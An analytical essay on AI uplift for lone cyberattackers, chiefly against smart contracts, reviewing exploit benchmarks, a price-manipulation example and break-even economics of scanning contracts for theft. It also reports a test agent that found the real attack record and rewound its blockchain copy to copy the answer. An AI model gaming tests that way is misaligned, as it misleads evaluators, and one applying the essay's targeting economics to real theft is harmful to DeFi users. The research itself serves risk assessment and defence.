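# AI Hacking Tools in the Hands of Lone Attackers: Smart Contracts, Financial Networks and Infrastructure

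## What a lone attacker needs, and what different systems expose

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, or to make it do something its owner did not intend, usually for money, information or disruption. Most attacks use a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit*, a working method of using it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Finding one in well-maintained software could take a specialist months, and for a long time the shortage of such specialists helped protect systems.

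AI models now do a good part of this work. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress on behalf of an industry body of large AI developers, described frontier models (the most capable at a given date) that find new vulnerabilities on their own. Governments and criminal gangs already had people who could do this, so the larger change may be for attackers who work alone. Do they now reach targets that they could not reach before, and if so, what would limit them?

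### The parts of an attack

An attack for money has up to five steps: finding a target, finding a flaw in it, building an exploit, moving through the network from the first compromised machine to the one the attacker needs, and turning access into money. Some attacks skip steps. For example, an attacker who buys a stolen password doesn't need an exploit.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates what each phase of a cyberattack costs without AI tools. Ten offensive-security experts at Google assessed thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 Equifax breach. They estimated how many days a median Google security specialist would need to repeat each phase, and the researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. "Weaponization", which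 covers making the exploit or malware, averaged about 36% of the cost, or $207,000, equal to about five months of one specialist's time. Reconnaissance, the study of the target, averaged 19%, or roughly a month. Delivering the attack, running the exploit, installing malware and keeping in contact with it each accounted for less than 10%.

These attacks were catastrophic or nearly so, and states carried out most of them. An ordinary break-in costs far less, but I expect the ranking to be more reliable than the dollar figures.

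More than half of the cost went on working out where to look and building the tool to break in, and both tasks mostly involve working with text and code.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged AI systems particularly good at discovering vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, later reported that its Mythos Preview beat every other model it tested on three benchmarks for building exploits. AI systems seemed to find it harder to move through a network. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors, and they knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By October, however, The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) described a group called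 CyberCartel that had used multiple AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 Latin American financial targets.

A lone attacker also has needs that have little to do with skill. Stealing from a bank requires an account to receive the money, and usually a person whose name is on it. A thief with a large sum in cryptocurrency has to spend coins whose movements anyone can follow. Sabotaging a power plant may require knowledge of that plant's own equipment, or help from an insider. AI can help with some of this, for instance by writing a persuasive message to an employee, but it cannot supply a bank account or an accomplice.

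The missing pieces matter because the jobs depend on one another. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume that an attacker must succeed at every necessary step. The chance of the whole attack is then a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of one step, given that the earlier ones worked. Take invented figures for the five jobs: 0.9, 0.5, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. The attack succeeds about once in 440 tries. If an AI model raises exploit building from 0.05 to 0.9, it succeeds about once in 25, an enormous gain. But even if AI made the first four jobs certain, the attacker would still fail four times in five, at the point of getting the money out.

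Murray and colleagues then estimate yearly harm by multiplying P by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage per success. AI could raise any of these. For example, a novice who sends ten times as many fraudulent emails does more harm without reaching any new kind of victim. A rise in total losses would therefore not by itself show that lone attackers can hit targets they couldn't before.

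### Who counts as a lone attacker

An isolated actor, or lone attacker, is a person or very small group with no state, criminal organisation or specialist team behind them. They may have any level of skill.

A scale from the research organisation RAND, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce, helps to place such people. It grades operations from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity):

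- OC1 is comparable to one person with limited professional experience, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is comparable to one broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some infrastructure of their own.
- OC3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also includes insiders.
- OC4 is comparable to 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state.
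- OC5 is comparable to 1,000 people with years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

A novice with a subscription to an AI model is plainly a lone attacker. *Uplift*, the difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and without it, should be easiest to see in novices, because they could do so little before. In October 2026, after breaches at seven or more financial institutions, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

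A skilled person working alone counts too, but it is harder to tell how much AI helps them, because they might have managed the same break-in anyway, only more slowly and against fewer targets. In what looks like the same South Korean campaign, the security firm CrowdStrike found a Chinese-speaking hacker using Claude and ARTEX, an AI tool for security testing, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Whether the campaign supports Lee's remark depends on how skilled that hacker already was.

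A state team does not count as a lone attacker, even if it uses the same model on the same terms. The FBI blames North Korean hackers for the theft of more than $6 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, and security experts believe these hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Even if one operator typed every request to the model, the operation would still have had a government's staff, money and protection, so its success is very little evidence of what a person without them could do.

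Insiders are hard to classify as lone attackers, because a disgruntled employee may act alone but gets their access from the job. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

Because the scale grades operations rather than people, it can show when a lone attacker gains new reach. Someone with $10,000 and a few weeks who directs many AI agents might mount an operation comparable to the work of ten professionals. That person would still be a lone attacker, but one operating at OC3. Murray and colleagues use the same scale, but they left hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure out of their scenarios as unrealistic. That seems fair as a reading of the past, but it means their results can't show whether such attacks are still unrealistic.

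### The models and the software around them

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and users access it over the internet. The provider can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues describe providers doing all of this, using automated classifiers to detect things like requests to write malware. Misuse can be hard to spot because a defender checking a system and an attacker breaking into it often ask for the same thing.

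An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the provider's controls. Bengio and colleagues note that its built-in safeguards are much easier to remove, and that nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. If a website takes down its own copy, that may stop a casual user but not a determined one. Open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones, and the *release lag* is the time until an open-weight model performs comparably. Meserole warned that distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

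An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight. While a chatbot can explain why a piece of code failed, an agent can also run the code, read the error, change something and try again all night.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model that handles repetition, memory and calls to outside tools, as *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) explains. A better scaffold can make the same model a more capable hacker. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outsiders who used one to draw out stronger cyber abilities than testing before release had found. Once an expert has built a good scaffold, many people who could not have built it can run it.

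### How a smart contract works

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and agree on. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. *Decentralised finance*, or DeFi, is trading, lending and similar financial services run by these programs.

A lending pool might hold 1,000,000 digital dollars from savers who want to earn interest. A borrower hands over tokens as security, and the contract lends up to 75% of their value, using the token's price on one small exchange. On an ordinary day the token trades at $1, so 1,000 tokens support a loan of $750. If the borrower never repays, the savers are safe because the pool keeps security worth more than the loan.

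Now suppose somebody buys heavily on that small exchange and briefly pushes the price to $10. The same 1,000 tokens now count as $10,000. The contract lends $7,500 against them, the borrower disappears, and the savers are left with tokens worth $1,000. The buying costs money, so the attack is profitable only if the loan is large enough to cover it. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into a server. The program runs exactly as written, but its developers trusted a bad source for the price.

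Real flaws can be smaller than this. Anthropic gives the example of Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service. In November 2025, an attacker withdrew other users' funds from Balancer by exploiting the direction in which its code rounded numbers.

### Four kinds of target

Four kinds of target differ in what they expose: contract code, crypto custody, banks and payment networks that move ordinary money, and physical infrastructure, including power, water and hospitals. *Custody* means the keys, people and systems that authorise the movement of stored crypto assets. The entries below describe the usual case, and each has exceptions.

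| Target | Public code? | Money directly from a flaw? | Reversible transfers? | Human check? | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract code | Usually | Often | No | No | Slow or impossible, unless the designers built in a way to pause or replace the code |
| Crypto custody | Mostly not | Only if it gives control of keys or approvals | No | Often, for large sums | New keys can take hours, too late for coins already gone |
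| Banks and payment networks | Mostly not | Rarely; a payment must also go through | Sometimes, if a bank acts before the money moves on | For some payments | Days to months, with testing and old systems in the way |
| Physical infrastructure | Mostly not | No; money comes from extortion | No transfer to reverse; operators must restore service | Operators watch, and safety systems may step in | Often slow, because repairs may wait for a shutdown |

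Of the systems a lone attacker might target, smart contracts come closest to requiring only skill. The attacker can read the code, copy it and practice on the copy without alerting anyone, and usually doesn't have to break into an office network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible transfers and accounts that need no identification among the basic features of cryptocurrency, so the thief already has the money before trying to cash it out. CyberInsider points out that contracts are immutable after deployment, which makes flaws hard to fix. If AI supplies skill and little else, lone attackers should gain first in attacks on smart contracts.

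Results are least likely to carry over to other systems when they depend on access to source code. Bengio and colleagues warn that success at analysing source code does not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot see the code, and most of a bank's code is not public.

The security writer Bruce Schneier has long held that a human process is a security feature, and in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* he counts its absence against smart contracts. Banks partly support this view. The South Korean breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, but a thief would still have to find a way to turn that data into money. Custody is a harder case for Schneier's view, because attackers can deceive the people who approve transfers. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's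 cyber-response agency, has warned of something similar at banks and technology firms, where attackers used AI to abuse trusted business workflows and trigger unauthorised payments. People who check payments are good at catching unusual ones but much worse at catching those that look routine.

To damage infrastructure, an attacker usually has to get from the office computers to the separate systems that run the machinery. Both infrastructure scenarios that Murray and colleagues model require this step, and both assume an attacker at OC4, the level of a capable state. Small operators may be less well protected than these scenarios assume. Meserole told Congress that water, energy, health and local government bodies with weak defences may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that this will probably change as more of the work is automated. An attacker who only wants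 to cause disruption also doesn't need to turn access into money, the step that failed four times in five in the invented figures above.

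## Simulated attacks on smart contracts

If AI helps lone attackers against smart contracts before other targets, tests on contracts are a good place to look for the effect. These tests are unusually easy to run. The code is public and the blockchain records every past balance, so researchers can copy both and let an AI agent attack the copy. Nobody loses any money, and researchers can measure the result in dollars.

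### How a test works

Many of these tests draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks on DeFi services. It holds 871 attacks, according to *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026), and each comes with a script that reruns the theft. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used the collection to build SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A test on one of them goes like this:

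1. The researchers copy the blockchain as it stood before the real attack and run the copy on their own machine. Contracts, balances and prices are the same as they were then.
2. They give an AI agent the contract's source code, its token balances and details of the exchanges that trade its tokens. The agent can write and run programs, and it starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency.
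3. The agent has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that takes money through it. It can run the script on the copy, look at what went wrong and try again.
4. A grading program runs the finished script and compares the agent's balance before and after. A gain of at least 0.1 units counts as a success.
5. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

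An agent attacking the lending pool described earlier would get nothing for just pointing out the bad price source. It would have to carry out the whole attack and end up with more money than it started with.

SCONE-bench gives the agent a million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to start with. That sum was worth more than $3 billion in January 2026. Real attackers can often use a *flash loan*, which lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same transaction. But arranging the loan adds steps to the exploit that the agent can often skip.

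### What the agents took

Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten models eight tries at each contract and counted the best try. Together, the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. That total isn't an estimate of what an attacker would earn, because every contract in the set had a flaw that somebody had already used, and the agent started at the right address. An attacker who doesn't know which contracts are flawed would spend most of their effort on sound ones.

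Many of the 405 attacks also took place before the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training data ends, so that data may include accounts of the attacks. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, which had a later cutoff, was tested on only 20 of the contracts and exploited 13.

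The success rate on the newer cases was similar to that in the full set (56% against 51%), but the sums were far smaller. A successful exploit was worth about $240,000 on average among the 19 newer ones, compared with about $2.7 million in the full set. Older attacks accounted for about 99% of the $550.1 million.

Dollar figures show differences between models that a count of successes misses. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract labelled FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also drained other pools of money that the same flaw exposed.

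In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran the test in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, using 12 attacks from after January 1, 2026, a date later than the cutoff of any model they tested. All the models were Anthropic's, and each again had eight tries. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts for about $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. Only Mythos Preview could exploit the contract of Makina, a DeFi service, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit the one labelled Truebit.

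Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public, so a lone attacker could not simply subscribe to it, but Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. They also published their test software, which developers can use to check a contract for weaknesses before launch and attackers can use to find weaknesses to exploit. The SCONE-bench team had already defended publication, arguing that attackers have a strong financial incentive to build such tools themselves.

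Published SCONE-bench scores seem to stop with Mythos Preview. The nearest sign of what newer models can do comes from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. In May, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of them. A later OpenAI model has since scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. I would be surprised if models this strong did worse than Mythos Preview on contracts, but a set of 12 contracts that one model has already solved can't show how much better they are.

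### How fast the takings grew

The most striking number from SCONE-bench is the doubling time. If simulated takings rise from R₀ to R₁ in T months, they double every

d = T / log₂(R₁ / R₀)

months. Agents took about $5,000 from the post-cutoff contracts at the start of the year that Xiao, Killian and colleagues studied, and $4.6 million at the end. That is 920 times as much, or just under ten doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 1.2 months. The researchers fitted a trend to the results of all the models and got 1.3 months. On the newer cases, Cheng and colleagues put it at 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and only 0.7 months since.

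Extrapolating this trend very far gives implausible results. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that smart contracts hold more than $100 billion. If the $35 million kept doubling every 0.7 months, it would pass that total in about eight months. Both teams expected the trend to level off.

Even as a description of the past, the doubling time depends heavily on two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, which made up 92% of the $4.6 million. Without them, the agents would have ended the year with about $370,000. If none of the original $5,000 came from those two, the doubling time becomes 1.9 months, which is still fast but gives a much lower forecast. FPC alone also supplied $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million total.

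The researchers' margin of error for the trend doesn't account for this problem, because they calculated it by resampling the models' results while keeping the same contracts. It shows how much the trend depends on which models they tested, but not how much it depends on which contracts thieves happened to rob in 2025.

Agents can also steal twice as much money without becoming twice as skilled. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found almost no relationship between the value of an exploit and the length and complexity of the contract's code. The value depended on how much money the contract held, so learning to exploit one more contract might add $3 million to a model's total, or $300. The researchers preferred to measure success in dollars because attackers care about money, which is reasonable, but to judge how fast agents are improving, I'd give more weight to the number of contracts they can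 exploit.

### When the answers are public

Another weakness of testing on past attacks is that a model may have read the answers in training, or an agent may find them during the test.

Models may have memorized some of the answers to EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026 with the crypto investor Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contains 117 serious flaws (120 as first published) from 40 audits, most of them open competitions in which people look for flaws in a contract's code. Agents are given separate tasks for detecting, patching and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

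The audit reports are public, though, and most date from 2024 and 2025. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that the best models had training cutoffs in mid to late 2025 and had probably seen them. It also checked some of the newer cases and found at least four "high-severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. In one, the supposed theft relied on a subtraction going below zero, which the programming language automatically blocks. An agent that read this code correctly would have scored lower than one that reported the nonexistent flaw.

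Memory of past attacks seems to help a model recognise a flaw more than exploit it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, found that scores on attacks after the models' training cutoff fell by 12 to 16 percentage points for detection but by only 2 to 6 for exploitation. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that supplies a model with general knowledge about past attacks. Without that help, a model reasoning directly from the contract code produced no working exploit in 88 cases, although most of those attacks were probably public before its training ended.

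An agent can also score well by looking up the answer during the test. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of the crypto investor a16z tested what a non-expert could do with an ordinary coding agent. They gave GPT-5.4 twenty past attacks that relied on manipulating a price, as in the lending-pool example, and it produced a profitable exploit for ten. They then discovered that it had been looking up the real thief's transaction in the public record and working from that. Once they cut off access to information from after each attack, it succeeded in two of the twenty cases.

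It took more than one attempt to cut off the agent's access to the real attacks. In one case, the agent moved its private copy of the blockchain forward in time, studied the real attack there, then moved the copy back and wrote its exploit.

Park and Gleason next gave the agent guidance based on the twenty attacks themselves, which was close to an answer key, and it succeeded in 14. In the other six, it identified the flaw every time (although its instructions had told it to look for a price manipulation) but then missed a step or rejected the right plan. In one case it found the correct strategy but gave up because it underestimated the profit. When the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted for longer and succeeded more often.

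Park and Gleason's evidence is limited, because they tested one model on 20 cases and deliberately chose a hard type of attack. But SCONE-bench agents also work on a local copy of a public blockchain, so some of their successes may have come from looking up the earlier theft, unless the researchers blocked every way to do so. The same doubt applies to Mythos Preview's results, because the 12 newer cases are also past attacks. Lookups can't explain every success, because two agents in the SCONE-bench study also found new flaws in two of 2,849 live contracts, where there was no earlier theft to look up.

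### No working exploit in 110 attempts

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports the result least consistent with SCONE-bench. It tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on EVMbench's detection tasks in late February and early March 2026. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, detected 47.5% of the flaws, close to the 45.6% that EVMbench's developers had first reported.

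The researchers then collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time all the models were finished, so no model could have seen them in training. Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

The table sets the two tests on real thefts beside the exploit tasks from EVMbench, which Peng and colleagues also ran.

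| | SCONE-bench, post-cutoff cases | EVMbench exploit tasks | 22 new incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries per model | 8 | Mostly 1 | Mostly 1 |
| Blockchain | Copy of the real one | Clean local one | Copy of the real one |
| Measure of success | Gain of at least 0.1 units | Share of the target money taken | Net profit |
| Best result | 13 of 20 (Opus 4.5) | 61.1% (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 of 22 (every model) |

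Peng and colleagues used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, all newer than the Opus 4.5 that did well on SCONE-bench, so weaker models can't explain the zero result. Lack of time can't explain it either, because their agents had six hours for each contract instead of one. The definition of success was also nearly the same, since both tests on real thefts required the agent to end up with more money than it started with.

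The number of tries matters, but not enough. Suppose Opus 4.5 had the same chance of success on every try at every SCONE-bench contract. To exploit 65% of them in eight tries, it would need a chance of about 12% each time:

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁸ ≈ 0.64

At that rate, 110 single attempts should still have produced about 13 successes. In reality, some contracts are much easier than others, so having only one try at each is an even less likely explanation for a complete failure.

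The remaining explanations for the gap are the choice of cases and the help that agents received. The 22 incidents were not all difficult. In six of them, all or nearly all the agents detected the flaw, usually a plain mistake in a single function, and agents had exploited similar mistakes elsewhere. I therefore suspect that the help explains most of the gap. A SCONE-bench agent starts with a huge sum of money, the contract's balances and exchange details, and a tool for finding the best way to swap tokens. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the information and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. They often failed because they didn't understand the other contracts that the target depended on, couldn't put the loans and transfers in the right order, or gave up after several failed transactions. Peng and colleagues accept that their stricter conditions account for part of the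 gap.

If that's right, agents in early 2026 could often complete an exploit when someone had gathered what they needed, but rarely when they had to gather it themselves. A skilled lone attacker can do this preparation. In EVMbench, detailed hints raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 95.8%.

The finding of zero successes is also limited evidence. With only 22 incidents, a model able to exploit one in eight would still fail on all of them about one time in twenty. Peng and colleagues accessed the models through an outside service and couldn't rule out that the service altered the models' performance. The models they tested are now old. Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12 under the easier SCONE-bench conditions, so nobody knows how it would have done on the 22 incidents, but I doubt it would have failed on all of them.

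The scaffold also changed the results. In five of six comparisons, the same model detected more flaws with an open-source scaffold than with its developer's own scaffold, by up to five percentage points. Rankings differed between test sets as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second at detection on EVMbench and last on the new incidents. Most agents ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

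Peng and colleagues warn that their detection scores probably overstate the agents' ability, because the scoring doesn't penalize reports of flaws that don't exist. These false alarms are a serious drawback for a company checking its own code, since somebody has to read every one. They are much less of a problem for an attacker, who can have the agent test each idea on a copy of the blockchain and keep only the ones that make money.

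An AI model can break a smart contract without making money from it, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompt to Pwn*. They used a system called REX to have five models from 2025 write exploits, and counted a success whenever the script broke a general safety rule, for example by creating tokens without permission, whether or not it earned anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 67.3% of a set of simple practice contracts but produced only four working exploits for 38 real incidents. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced one each. Against one real contract, a model worked out how to create unlimited tokens and stopped there, while the human expert's script went on to exchange them for ether.

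Xiao, Wang and colleagues also found that success rose from 27% to 58% when they returned error messages to the models and allowed up to four rounds. Agents now use error messages to try again on their own, which probably accounts for part of the progress since.

### What a simulation leaves out

An agent attacking a copy of a blockchain is its only user. On the real blockchain, other people may see an attack before it happens, because transactions often wait in public for a short time before they take effect. Trading bots scan these waiting transactions for anything profitable, and a bot that spots a theft can copy it and pay to have its copy processed first.

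This seems to have happened to Makina, the service whose contract only Mythos Preview could exploit in the rerun. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* puts the real theft, on January 20, 2026, at 1,299 ether, or about $4.13 million. The person who prepared the attack did not carry it out. AMBCrypto (2026) reported that a security firm's alarm flagged suspicious activity one block, or about 12 seconds, before a bot at a second address took the money. Most of it, 1,023 ether, went to a block builder, a business that decides the order of transactions. The builder returned about 920 ether and kept a 10% reward, according to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026). The original attacker got at most about a fifth of the money, and perhaps nothing, whereas SCONE-bench counts the full value of the same attack.

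Some rivals who get ahead of an attacker return the money they take. In July 2023, a trader known as c0ffeebabe.eth used a bot to get ahead of thieves who were attacking the exchange Curve, and returned the $5.4 million it took, according to Fortune (2023). SEAL's *Whitehat Rescues*, a list kept by a crypto security group, lists 24 rescues worth $77.7 million. Such rescues are not a reliable defense. The list includes rescues of about $90,000 and $144,000 during the Balancer attack, in which the thief got away with more than $120 million.

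The simulation also lacks live monitoring. The Makina alarm came too late for a person to prevent the theft, but it helped the service pause its other operations. Defenders have a better chance of stopping an attack that needs several transactions over a few minutes, but nearly all the attacks in DeFiHackLabs fit into a single transaction, so the benchmarks built from it concentrate on the thefts that are hardest to interrupt.

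The simulation also ends as soon as the agent's balance goes up, so a SCONE-bench score doesn't measure how well an agent could help a thief cash out.

SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that began with a stolen key or a deceived employee, because these were judged to be beyond the agent. Three AI models voted on which attacks to include, and people settled the disagreements. Leaving out these thefts makes sense for a test of skill with code, but it means the results don't carry over to crypto custody. An agent that can exploit every contract in the set might still be unable to persuade someone at an exchange to approve a transfer.

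## When an automated attack pays for itself

Unlike the agents in most of the simulations, a real attacker has to search through sound contracts to find a flawed one, and pays for every scan. Whether the search makes money depends on four quantities:

expected profit per scan = p × q × V − c

Here p is the chance that a scan finds a usable flaw, q is the chance of using it before a rival thief or a rescuer gets there, V is the value taken, and c is the cost of the scan. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even value:

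V* = c / (p × q)

If a scan costs $1, one scan in 1,000 finds a flaw, and the attacker wins the race half the time, flaws have to be worth $2,000 on average for the attacker to break even. An attacker can also use the formula to choose targets, because anyone can look up roughly how much a contract holds before paying to scan it.

### A sweep of 2,849 contracts

On October 3, 2025, Xiao and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, tried such a search on a private copy of Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain that works much like Ethereum. People had launched 9,437,874 contracts on Binance Smart Chain in the previous six months. The team kept only tokens that had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. That left 2,849 contracts, and the team knew of no flaws in any of them.

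GPT-5 scanned each contract once, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per scan. It found two flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109 per flaw. This calculation assumes the attacker has no rivals, so q is 1.

So small a margin is easy to wipe out or multiply:

| Case | Break-even value | Average result per flaw found |
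|---|---|---|
| As tested | $1,738 | $109 profit |
| Scans ten times cheaper | $174 | $1,673 profit |
| Attacker wins half the races | $3,476 | $815 loss |
| Both changes | $348 | $750 profit |

An attacker who lost just 6% of the races would have made nothing. But scan costs can fall much further than q, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been dropping quickly.

Another reason to expect cheaper attacks is that newer models use fewer tokens, the units of text that users pay for. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. That saving may not carry over to a sweep, because it was measured on successful exploits and 2,847 of the 2,849 scans found nothing. An attacker would save more by having the agent give up sooner on sound contracts, or by using a cheap filter to skip them.

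Two flaws also provide very little evidence about p. The observed rate is one flaw per 1,425 contracts, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 11,800 to one in 400. At $1.22 per scan and with no rivals, the break-even value could be between about $480 and $14,000. Even if the true rate equals the observed one, a repeat on the same number of similar contracts would find at most one flaw about 41% of the time. In those cases it would lose money if the average value per flaw stayed the same.

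The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about V, which may be even greater. Suppose one contract in 100,000 had a flaw worth $1 million. Such contracts would add $10 to the expected revenue of every scan, far more than the scan costs, yet a sweep of 2,849 contracts would have a 97% chance of missing them all. This example is hypothetical but plausible, since two contracts supplied most of the simulated takings in SCONE-bench's newer cases. The sweep shows that an agent can find unknown flaws at a cost close to their value, but not what a long campaign would earn.

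### Getting there first

The fate of the two flaws gives some idea of q. In one, a token contract's function for estimating a user's rewards mistakenly credited the user with extra tokens. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers and got no answer. While the team was arranging a rescue with SEAL, the crypto security group, an anonymous stranger recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

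The other flaw, in a service for launching tokens, let anyone claim certain trading fees. The team found no way to contact the service's developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Thieves with the same agent could probably have taken the money from both contracts by acting immediately. If they had waited a week, they would have lost the fees to the other attacker and perhaps the tokens to the rescuer. Other people were evidently searching contracts worth only a few thousand dollars, although nobody knows whether they used AI. The value at stake can also change during a delay, as with the token flaw, which could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June but only about $2,500 by the time of the sweep.

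Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimate the effect of delay more broadly. For 19 past thefts, they measured the time between the flaw's appearance on the blockchain and the attack, which was more than 24 days in half of the cases. They then randomly paired these times with their agents' running times to estimate how often an agent would have finished before the attack.

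The headline figures fall from 86–89% with no delay to 6–21% after a week, but the ranges aren't comparable because only the later one counts the agents' failures to write an exploit. Excluding those failures, the best model would have beaten the thief about 86% of the time with no delay, 50% after a day and 39% after a week. Most of these thieves acted before capable agents existed, so q is probably lower now. But the sample leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which would have given an attacker more time.

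### Thieves, bounty hunters and owners

Gervais and Zhou's system, A1, gives an ordinary AI model six tools for gathering information about a contract and testing exploits on a copy of the blockchain. The model has up to five attempts per run and gets feedback on what went wrong after each one. A1 reports an exploit only if it works when executed.

A1 ran twice with each of six models on 36 past incidents, 432 runs in all. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the incidents. The other ten often required a long, finely tuned series of token transfers. On 27 cases from VERITE, a benchmark built around an older automated tool, A1 exploited 17 (63%) and another such tool, ItyFuzz, exploited 10. This comparison puts A1 at a disadvantage because the benchmark contains only cases that VERITE's own tool had solved. A1's exploits were worth $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from a single contract.

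The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59, and Gemini Flash in 15.3% at about three cents. Counting only fees, each success on these flawed contracts cost over 30 times as much with o3-pro as with Gemini Flash. A lone attacker might therefore scan widely with a cheap model and save an expensive one for contracts that hold a lot of money.

Gervais and Zhou then considered a race between an attacker and a defender who both have A1. The defender is a bounty hunter, who reports flaws in other people's contracts for a reward. Each scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, and each side wins half the races. The attacker keeps the full value of the exploit and the bounty hunter gets 10% of it. Under these assumptions, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and bounty hunters when it is worth $60,000.

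The break-even values are too low. The paper describes $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, although the average was $3.59, and the calculation omits runs in which o3-pro fails on an exploitable contract. Using the average cost and the measured success rate raises the break-even values to about $13,000 and $132,000. The tenfold gap remains because the corrections raise both values by the same proportion.

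The gap depends on how much of the money each side keeps. If attackers lose half of their takings to bots, helpers and laundering, the gap shrinks to five times, and it would disappear if they kept only 10%. If a contract has no bounty, a bounty hunter could never recover the cost of a scan, so the gap is infinite.

Equal chances of winning are also a strong assumption. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models researchers and attackers who choose how hard to search. In that model, a larger bounty increases researchers' pay and makes them search harder, which lowers q, the attacker's chance of finding a bug first.

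Researchers who report bugs for bounties also face requirements that attackers don't. Bounty platforms have responded to a flood of poor AI-written reports with deposits, submission limits and demands for a working demonstration. In a worked example by Oyama and colleagues, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers taking part from about 26 to 9. A1's users would at least have the demonstration ready, since the system produces a working exploit.

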